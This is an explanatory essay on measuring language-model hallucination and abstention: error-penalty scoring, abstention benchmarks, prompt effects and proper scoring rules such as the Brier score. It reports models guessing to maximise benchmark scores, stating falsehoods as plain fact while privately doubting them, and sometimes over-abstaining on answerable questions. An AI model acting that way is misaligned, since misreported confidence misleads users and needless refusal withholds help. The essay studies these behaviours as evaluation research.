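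If an exam gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*. Even a blind guess on a four-option question has an expected score of 0.25. Some possible answer always has a chance above zero of being right, so abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes and however harmful a wrong answer would be outside the exam.

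*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in Nature) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but deducting even a tenth of a point for each error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

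The researchers then told both models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. With no change to the model, this instruction cut GPT-5-mini's non-answers from 63.2% to 1.5% and raised its accuracy to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. GPT-5-mini also seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. It attempted about another 62% of the questions and gained about 6 percentage points of accuracy, so roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right, assuming its other answers stayed about as good as before.

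Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

### A penalty with a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and telling the model how many. Let *t* be the confidence threshold, the probability of being right above which the examiner wants an answer. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t* / (1 − *t*). For a model with probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

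*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A model that wants the best score should therefore answer when it is more than *t* sure and abstain when it is less sure. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. The expected scores for answering are then:

| Chance of being right | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
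|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for an abstention. If *t* is 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

The penalty also lowers the scores of overconfident advisers. In the invented example of two advisers and a hundred questions, Adviser A claimed 90% confidence in 70 answers and got 49 right. At *t* = 0.75 it would give all 70 answers and score 49 − 21 × 3 = −14, worse than if it had said nothing. Adviser B would give only the 50 answers it rated at 90%, get 45 right, and score 45 − 5 × 3 = 30.

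Penalizing errors is an old idea in human exams. Anthropic already reports a "net score" that deducts one point per error, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues add the "open rubric", which includes the scoring rule in the question itself. A model can then guess only when guessing is harmless. They want developers to apply open rubrics to the main benchmarks, because separate tests for hallucination (confident, plausible falsehoods) rarely appear on the leaderboards.

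### The test on four models

Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with SimpleQA. They wanted to know whether different scoring would give developers a reason to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

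The table shows average scores without the safeguard and then with it.

| | Scoring unstated, no penalty | Scoring unstated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
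| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's score, so a developer trying to top the leaderboard would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the question stated the penalty. Each would have scored higher by never answering, which is strong evidence of overconfidence.

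The case for stating the scoring is weaker than the case for the penalty. The second column shows that a penalty makes the safeguard worthwhile even when the model doesn't know about the penalty. Stating the scoring affects whether the safeguard is worthwhile mainly when there is no penalty, and in that condition the researchers changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The small gains in the third column therefore come from a different procedure. Stating the penalty also raised the models' scores before any safeguard was applied, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5.

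### Objections to the proposal

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. Whether models follow a stated threshold even in a test is a separate question that needs testing, and the right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which fits any threshold *t* between 0 and 1.

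They also admit that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining is crude, since it has no category for hedged replies such as "I would guess". A related weakness is that the score depends only on whether the model's confidence is above or below *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a model gains nothing by distinguishing answers it is 80% sure of from those it is 99% sure of.

Heavy penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. If each of those errors made the key wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 0.35 at *t* = 0.9 instead of 1.

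A larger gap in the evidence is that the experiment compared scores and trained no models. It shows that penalties would favour a more cautious system, but not that accuracy benchmarks made current systems reckless. Ravikumar describes more direct evidence from Yin and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them more likely to try to use software tools they didn't have, even when the training consisted of school mathematics problems and involved no tools. Ravikumar argues that the models learned always to produce something because the training gave no reward for declining to answer.

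Ravikumar supports rescoring the benchmarks but considers it insufficient. Benchmark scores influence which models companies release, but they affect training only when a benchmark doubles as training data, and they don't determine how a company's product should behave when a patient or a client asks for advice. He also mentions an existing index with a penalty of 1, which has not yet solved the problem, since only three of 36 models scored above zero on it.

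### Checking the question or checking the answer

Backus and Little say that checking answers may fail to produce honesty, while Kalai and colleagues rely on it. The two results are compatible because the penalty for an error differs. In the agency example, a right guess leaves the expert with a reputation of 100%, while a wrong guess or an admission of ignorance leaves 71%. Right-or-wrong grading has the same structure, since a mistake loses no more marks than a blank. If the agency head took every mistake as proof of incompetence, the values for a right guess, a wrong guess and an admission would be 100%, 0% and 71%, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring with *t* = 0.71. An examiner can create that scale by announcing it, but someone judging a reputation is limited to what a mistake shows about the person who made it.

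The remedies also catch different failures. If a pundit calls the result of a very close election certain and happens to be right, checking the answer reveals no mistake, but checking whether the question could be answered with certainty does. Checking only the question misses an expert's wrong answer to an answerable question.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some real questions are inherently unanswerable. SimpleQA can't show how a model handles those, since every question in it has a known answer. To test this, an evaluator has to include unanswerable questions and see whether the model tries to answer them.

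An evaluator must know the truth to score an answer with a penalty, but can check a question without waiting for the truth to emerge. This check is still demanding, because the evaluator must understand the evidence well enough to say whether it could support a firm answer. For example, if a regulator asks whether a new chemical will cause cancer in thirty years, a competent reviewer can say today whether anyone can be sure.

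## Counting admissions of ignorance in language models

Evaluators can avoid much of the work of judging whether a question is answerable by writing questions that a language model has no way of answering. They then count how often the model admits that it cannot answer.

### Questions a model cannot answer

For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 3,000 such questions, 750 of each of four kinds. The first kind asks about people, institutes or scientific concepts that the researchers made up. The second asks about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The third asks about real facts so obscure that a model has probably never learned them. The fourth comes with a short invented document about law, medicine, finance, technology or the news, in which the researchers blacked out the only passage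 containing the answer.

The kinds differ in what an evaluator must know to score a reply.

| Kind of question | Can a definite answer be right? | Replies that were definite and right | What the evaluator must know to score an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person, place or idea | No | 0% | That it doesn't exist |
| Document with the answer removed | No | 0% | That the answer is missing |
| Event after the cutoff | Yes, by luck | 4.8% | The answer and the model's cutoff |
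| Obscure fact | Yes | 23.6% | The answer |

An evaluator doesn't need an answer key to count how often a model declines any of these questions. Nor is a key needed to count false assertions about invented entities and redacted documents, because every definite answer is false. For the other two kinds, the evaluator needs a key to tell false assertions from lucky guesses or real knowledge. As the last row shows, models sometimes knew "obscure" facts, so declining those questions wasn't always the right response.

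None of these counts shows whether a model that knows only some of the answers declines the questions it would get wrong. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this by letting the model answer or abstain, then making it guess wherever it abstained. Scoring all the answers, including the forced guesses, against an answer key gives the share of wrong answers that the model had withheld and the share of right answers that it had given. A model that abstains at random withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate.

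### Ignorance, refusal and unclear replies

A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still know how, so Zong and colleagues separate epistemic abstention, withholding an answer for lack of support, from refusal on safety grounds. By contrast, the abstention category in Robertson, Liang and colleagues' *KGHaluBench* (2026) covers refusing, deflecting the question and admitting to not recognising its subject, and each earns one point out of a possible three. Şenol and colleagues also count any explicit non-answer as an abstention.

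Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking harmless questions, which a model is unlikely to refuse. They can also have readers record the reason given for each non-answer, although a model might claim ignorance about something it has been trained not to discuss. If there is an answer key, requiring a guess is a stricter check, since a model that then answers correctly probably had the knowledge. This check may fail for real safety refusals, because the model may also refuse to guess.

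Even without refusals, it can be hard to tell whether a reply is an abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared two methods of counting abstentions. In the first, a language model judged the whole reply, and in the second, a rule looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one reasoning model, the first method counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the second counted 1%. An abstention rate therefore means little unless the evaluator explains what counted as an abstention.

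### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

Şenol and colleagues sort replies into abstentions, hedges, definite right answers and definite wrong answers. In a separate turn, they ask the model for its confidence from 0 to 100. They then compute three scores between 0 and 1:

- restraint = (abstentions + hedges) / all replies
- avoidance of false assertion = 1 − (definite wrong answers / all replies)
- calibration = 1 − the expected calibration error of the definite answers (the average gap between their confidence and accuracy)

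The Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) is 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance + 0.25 × calibration. The researchers set these weights before seeing the results, based on their judgement that a definite falsehood does the most harm.

A hedged answer gets full marks for both restraint and avoidance, even if it is made up. A model could get a perfect score on both by starting every fabricated answer with "I may be wrong". Its calibration score would be undefined, because that score uses only definite answers.

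The researchers have good reason to exclude abstentions from calibration. They told models to report a confidence of 0 when giving no answer, but compliance ranged from 6.9% to 79.6% of abstentions. When they didn't comply, most models usually reported full confidence, apparently as a yes/no flag. Others gave figures such as 95 to 98, plausibly to express confidence in their decision to abstain. Evaluators who included those numbers in a calibration formula would be wrongly treating them as confidence that an answer was correct.

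Fourteen models entered the main analysis. This table gives seven of them, with the reply shares worked out from the published scores.

| | Abstained or hedged | Definite and right | Definite and wrong | Calibration | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 0.857 | 0.813 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 2.7% | 11.1% | 0.583 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 10.3% | 32.3% | 0.447 | 0.589 |
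| Gemma 4 31B | 56.9% | 3.7% | 39.4% | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 12.7% | 49.7% | 0.577 | 0.483 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 8.9% | 63.1% | 0.631 | 0.408 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% | 0.304 | 0.315 |

The four Claude models in the panel took the top four places. In all four pairs of older and newer models from the same family, the newer one had the higher EHQ, by 0.052 on average. Four pairs are too few for the researchers' test to reach statistical significance, whatever the results.

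### Restraint did not predict calibration

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest restraint of any model, at 0.861, but its calibration was middling, at 0.583. GPT-5.4-mini had a restraint of only 0.280 but the second-best calibration, at 0.631. GPT-4o mini abstained or hedged almost exactly as often as GPT-5.4-mini, yet its calibration was half as good. Knowing only how often these models admitted ignorance would therefore have been little help in interpreting their stated confidence.

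GPT-5.4-mini had the second-best score, 0.631, but that still means an average gap of 37 percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. About 12% of its definite answers were right, so its average stated confidence in them was at most about 49%. It worded these answers as plain fact and expressed serious doubt only when asked for a number, so a user who reads only the answer doesn't see that doubt.

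Şenol and colleagues' third research question is how the scores relate across all 14 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.33 between restraint and calibration (95% interval −0.20 to 0.67) and 0.42 between avoidance and calibration (−0.12 to 0.74). Both intervals include zero as well as fairly strong positive correlations, so the study gives no reliable evidence that restraint and calibration move together, but it can't rule that out. A larger panel of models might well find a moderate link.

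Restraint and avoidance had a correlation of 0.99, mostly because of how they are defined. They differ only by the share of definite right answers, which is small on questions chosen to be unanswerable and zero for half of those questions.

The calibration score also has an odd meaning on that half. If every definite answer is wrong, calibration is 1 minus the average confidence, so a model scores best by reporting 0% confidence in something it has just asserted. When the researchers weighted the four kinds of question equally in the calibration score, Claude 5 Sonnet fell from first place to fourth overall.

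### Checks on the scores

Fixed rules classified the replies. To check the rules, two people independently labelled 560 replies without knowing which model had written them. The two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Kappa between the rules and the final human labels was only 0.41, rising to 0.67 when the labels distinguished only between restraint and a definite answer.

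The classifier's rules missed many cautious replies, which understated restraint by about 14 percentage points. The understatement was about 12 points smaller for Claude models than for the others, so part of Claude's lead in restraint comes from classifier error. The error doesn't explain the whole lead, since the same four models ranked highest when the researchers recomputed EHQ from the human labels, and no model moved more than three places. However, each model had only 40 labelled replies, enough to check the rough ordering but too few to correct the scores.

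A model that declines every question would also get a high restraint score. To test for this, Şenol and colleagues restored the missing passage in 259 of the redacted documents. Models showed restraint on 96.6% of the redacted versions and answered 99.2% of the restored versions correctly, so they were clearly responding to the missing passage. The study has no such comparison for the other three kinds of question, where some restraint may be over-caution.

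The results apply only to models that answered without reasoning first. The researchers rejected any reply for which the provider reported reasoning tokens (text that the model generates before its answer) and excluded models that couldn't meet this condition. They also excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro because its provider had cut off a third of its answers mid-sentence. Its rank would have been anywhere from sixth to last, depending on how the fragments were treated.

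### One line in the prompt

How often a model admits ignorance also depends heavily on its instructions. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on general-knowledge trivia with known answers. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold and the reward for abstaining, using the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Some prompts added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

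At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should make a model more cautious. Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

With the line, abstention was already 93% at a threshold of 0.5, which left it little room to rise. But Moon also tried other models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Some of these abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold still added at most 3.4 points for them.

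Other wording changes also mattered more than the threshold. At 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a simple statement that abstaining was allowed produced 55%. Some models also declined a question at a lower threshold, such as 0.5, but answered it at a higher one, such as 0.9, which is inconsistent if the model's belief about the answer stays the same. Across five thresholds, the models did this on 13.5% of questions on average. Moon notes that the threshold might have changed the model's belief, so not every reversal is necessarily a mistake.

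Not knowing their chances of being right was only part of the models' difficulty. In a further test on 50 questions, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

Prompts also affect how often larger commercial models admit ignorance. When Zong and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 29%. Under the same instruction, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered 0.2%. Their own prompt asks for a confidence score, states rewards and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With that prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers, compared with 88% under the plain instruction, but gave 81%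 of the answers it would have got right, compared with 47%.

### Whether abstention follows stated confidence

If a model's stated confidence and its abstentions came from the same judgement, it would abstain on the answers it was least sure of. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using ten models and three sets of questions, from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty between 0.1 and 100 for an error. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% sure when it is 100.

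The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was about 51%, yet at penalties of 10 or more its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence on only 19% of questions. If it had followed that confidence, its average score (scaled for the size of the penalty) would have risen from −0.69 to about zero. All ten models would have scored higher on this test by following their stated confidence. Instructing the models to use the confidence figure when deciding made almost no difference.

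However, a model's decisions can agree with its stated confidence without the model being honest, because a model that states high confidence on every question is consistent if it answers them all. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement, at 62%, but its stated confidence averaged 85% and it was wrong on most of the questions.

Moon cites two other studies that found more responsive models. In Kalai and colleagues' test, the four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though still too rarely at high thresholds. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicts abstention and, in one model, causes it. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold, whereas Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold itself. So models can connect confidence to abstention to some extent, but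 an evaluator can't assume that a given model does so under a given prompt.

### Current frontier models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions with known answers on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models to answer only if confident, so the results show how they behave when encouraged to abstain. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes this the index with a penalty of 1 that Ravikumar mentions. At its release in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of 36.

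Scores have risen a great deal since then. Before the test's latest revision, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44. The revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, came out in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't fully right. Combining it with accuracy or the net score gives the approximate shares below. The figures for Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* and apparently describe the older version, so they aren't comparable with the other two.

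| | Version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Older | 63% | 19% | 18% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Older | 51% | 7% | 42% | 44 |

The "partly right or unanswered" column gives only an upper limit on how often each model abstained, because the published figures combine partly right answers with unanswered questions. Astra and Argon have about the same net score, but Astra answers more questions correctly and Argon gives far fewer wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost three points, as it would at a confidence threshold of 0.75, Argon would score about 29 and Astra about 6, so which model is the better adviser depends on how serious a mistake would be.

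The hallucination rate is misleading on its own because a model can bring it to zero by never answering. On the older version, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

### Training models to reason

AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests whether models abstain on unanswerable questions. Its main finding, given in its subtitle, is that models trained to reason before answering "fail on unanswerable questions". That fits the work Ravikumar describes, in which reasoning training made models more likely to try to use tools they didn't have.

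Later evidence bears only indirectly on AbstentionBench's finding. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam. With reasoning, its calibration error fell from 0.74 to 0.47, but at high penalties its decisions agreed with its stated confidence on 12% of questions, down from 18%. Reasoning seems to have improved this model's calibration without making its decisions more consistent with its stated confidence. The comparison covers one pair of models on questions that have answers, and Şenol and colleagues excluded reasoning altogether, so neither study retests AbstentionBench's finding.

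Gemini 4 Argon is some evidence that the problem isn't inherent in reasoning. It generates about 62,000 tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' wider index, many of them presumably reasoning, and still declines many questions it might otherwise get wrong. This doesn't show whether it also declines questions that have no answer.

### What a model's admission is evidence of

Condition C1 of the humility heuristic requires that an adviser who admits ignorance about one thing be less likely to make a false assertion about another. Şenol and colleagues' results give this condition some support when the listener doesn't know which model is answering. Models that scored well on invented entities also tended to score well on later events and obscure facts, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91. If a model admits that it doesn't know about an imaginary institute, this is therefore a sign that it is less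 likely to make up an election result.

The support doesn't clearly extend to missing information in a document. Scores on the redacted documents had correlations of only −0.21 to 0.02 with scores on the other three kinds, though the intervals were wide. Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented entities but first on redacted documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented entities but eleventh on redacted documents. If a model's answer states that it has no knowledge of a case, a lawyer shouldn't infer that the model will also report a missing termination date in a contract.

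An admission may also reveal more about the prompt than about the model. A company that builds a chatbot can add a line like Moon's without its customers seeing it, and an "I don't know" then suggests that such a line is there. This can still satisfy C1, because a model under that instruction asserts fewer falsehoods. But it also asserts fewer truths, and the heuristic works only if false assertions fall by a larger proportion. They did under Zong and colleagues' plain instruction. GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite withheld 47% and 16%. Zong and colleagues needed an answer key to measure this, and a customer who sees only the admissions can't tell whether they replace wrong answers or right ones.

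C1 also may not hold from one message to the next. Moon trained a small model to abstain according to the stated threshold, and with the threshold at 0.75 it answered only 1% of questions. When the prompt also asked it to reply in a few words, it answered more than 90%. A user who had often seen the model admit ignorance would have been wrong to expect the same caution after asking it to be brief.

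## The Brier score and other proper scoring rules

An evaluator with verified outcomes can score an adviser's stated confidence directly, without inferring anything from how often the adviser admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for errors goes part of the way, but it depends only on whether the adviser's confidence is above or below a threshold. The Brier score depends on the exact figure. Let *c* be the stated confidence, and let *z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for one answer is

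(*c* − *z*)²

and the score for a set of answers is the average. A right answer at 90% scores 0.01 and a wrong one at 90% scores 0.81. Lower is better, and an adviser who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens.

The formula comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it is twice today's figure. In his example, ten forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on today's scale). It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on today's scale).

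### Why honesty gives the best score

Suppose an adviser believes that its answer has probability *p* of being right but states *c*. It expects to score (1 − *c*)² with probability *p* and *c*² with probability 1 − *p*. On average that is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The adviser controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *c* = *p* and positive otherwise. It therefore gets its best expected score only by stating its true belief, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, call a score proper if no report has a better expected value than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

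The proof is about the adviser's own belief, so an honest adviser with inaccurate beliefs will still score badly. The incentive against small departures from honesty is also weak. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that being off by 10 percentage points worsens the Brier score by only 0.01 on average, whatever the true probability.

A linear score, which uses the absolute difference between *c* and *z* instead of the squared difference, isn't proper. Its expected value is *p* + *c*(1 − 2*p*). If *p* is above one half, the expected score falls as *c* rises, so the adviser does best by claiming 100%.

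The logarithmic score is proper. It is −ln *c* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. The table gives the expected scores of an adviser who is really 70% sure.

| Stated confidence | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident errors. The penalty for a wrong answer never exceeds 1 under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, it is 4.6 at 99% confidence, 6.9 at 99.9%, and infinite at 100%.

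*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the Brier score is too lenient on forecasts that rule out possible events. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.10 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, so the 0% forecast gets the better (lower) score. The paper considers the 0% forecast a failure and the 25% forecast a reasonable attempt. Under the logarithmic score, the 25% forecast does far better, with an expected score of 0.40 against infinity for the 0% forecast.

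The complaint is fair if people will act on "0%" as though the event were impossible. But under the logarithmic score, a single wrong answer at 100% confidence incurs an infinite penalty, which even 10,000 good answers can't offset. Language models often claim full confidence, so an evaluator comparing them on this score will probably have to cap the penalty.

### Murphy's decomposition

A single average doesn't reveal why an adviser scored well or badly. In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the *N* answers by stated confidence. At each level *c*ₖ there are *n*ₖ answers, of which a share *o*ₖ is right, and the share of right answers overall is *ō*. Then

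Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

where

- calibration error is the average of (*c*ₖ − *o*ₖ)², weighted by *n*ₖ / *N*
- resolution is the average of (*o*ₖ − *ō*)², with the same weights
- uncertainty is *ō*(1 − *ō*)

Calibration error is zero for a perfectly calibrated adviser. (Meteorologists call this term "reliability", although lower is better.) Resolution is higher when answers at different confidence levels differ more in how often they are right. It is similar to discrimination but does not depend on whether accuracy rises with confidence. An adviser who was right more often at 60% than at 90% would have positive resolution but poor discrimination. Uncertainty is largest when half the answers are right, and stated confidence has no effect on it.

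Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to get the same three numbers. The evaluator scores the adviser's answers three times, first with the stated confidence, then with each stated figure replaced by the share of answers at that level that were right, and finally with every figure replaced by *ō*, the overall share of right answers. The first score minus the second is the calibration error, the third minus the second is the resolution, and the third is the uncertainty. The method works for other scores too, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general split in this way. With Murphy's formulas, the parts may not add up exactly to the Brier score if the evaluator puts different figures, such as 81% and 87%, into one group.

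### The two advisers' scores

In the invented example, two advisers each faced a hundred questions. Adviser A said it didn't know the answer to 30 of them and answered the other 70 with 90% confidence, getting 49 right. Adviser B answered 50 with 90% confidence, getting 45 right, and the other 50 with 60% confidence, getting 30 right.

| | A's 70 answers | B's 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.04 | 0 |
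| Resolution | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.165 |

A would have scored the same by stating 50% confidence after every answer. If the evaluator counts its thirty admissions as 50%, each receives a score of exactly 0.25, so its average over all 100 questions is still 0.25. A, the humbler adviser, therefore has the worse score as well as the worse calibration.

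The gap between A's and B's Brier scores is 0.085. A's calibration error accounts for 0.04 of that, almost half, and a listener could remove it by reading A's "90%" as 70%. Zhu and Ebert note that relabelling can't improve resolution. A would therefore still score 0.21 on its answers, which is worse than B's score.

### Why a low score doesn't prove good calibration

A hypothetical Adviser C answers the same 100 questions as B and also gets 75 right. C gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, all of them right, and 50 at 60% confidence, 25 of them right. C is off by 10 percentage points at both levels, while B is perfectly calibrated. Yet C's Brier score is 0.135, better than B's 0.165. C's calibration error adds 0.01 to its score, but its resolution subtracts 0.0625, compared with 0.0225 for B.

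*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that the Brier score mixes discrimination with calibration, so it can be used only to compare calibration, not to measure it in absolute terms. The score is unreliable even for comparisons, since it ranks B and C in the wrong order. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ranked 15 language models by Brier score and called the top one the best calibrated. Their finding that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated shows only that it didn't have the lowest Brier score, and the two models' scores were equal to three decimal places.

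Good calibration does not guarantee a useful adviser. Brier noted that, besides comparing forecasts with what happened, a user needs to know how often the forecaster gives high or low probabilities, because those forecasts are generally the most useful.

A perfect Brier score of 0 can be a warning sign. An adviser who states the true probability *p* of every event still has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) on each, which is above zero unless the event is certain or impossible. Hoessly therefore suggests that a clinical model with a score of 0 may be overfitted, or that someone has made a mistake.

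### Comparing scores on different questions

The uncertainty term makes scores from different question sets hard to compare. In one of Hoessly's simulations, forecasts that added 10 percentage points to every patient's true risk had a median Brier score of 0.064. In another, perfect forecasts had a worse median score, 0.168, because the patients' outcomes were less predictable.

Mixing easy and hard questions in one test also affects which skills the score rewards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special insight into the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who has no special insight into the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better score, about 0.10. Predicting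 every rare event is arguably the greater achievement, but it lowers the average score on those questions by only 0.0475.

When advisers rate their own answers, the problem arises even if they all face the same questions, because each adviser's uncertainty term depends on its own accuracy. *PredictaBoard* (2025) explains that a forecaster who always states the overall share of right answers, *q*, gets a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*). An adviser who is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one who is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24, though both are perfectly calibrated.

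One common remedy is the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the adviser's score to the score of a simple reference forecast. B gets 0.12 and A gets −0.19 when the reference is each adviser's own share of right answers. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that this version is no longer proper, except in the limit of a very large sample, because the outcomes being forecast also determine the reference.

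Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that, for scores that average over separate forecasts, no proper score gives every unskilled forecast the same expected value, so no single score marks zero skill. On A's 70 answers, for example, saying 50% every time scores 0.25 and saying 70% every time scores 0.21, although neither takes any skill. They suggest requiring an adviser to beat the best unskilled forecast, which A fails to do.

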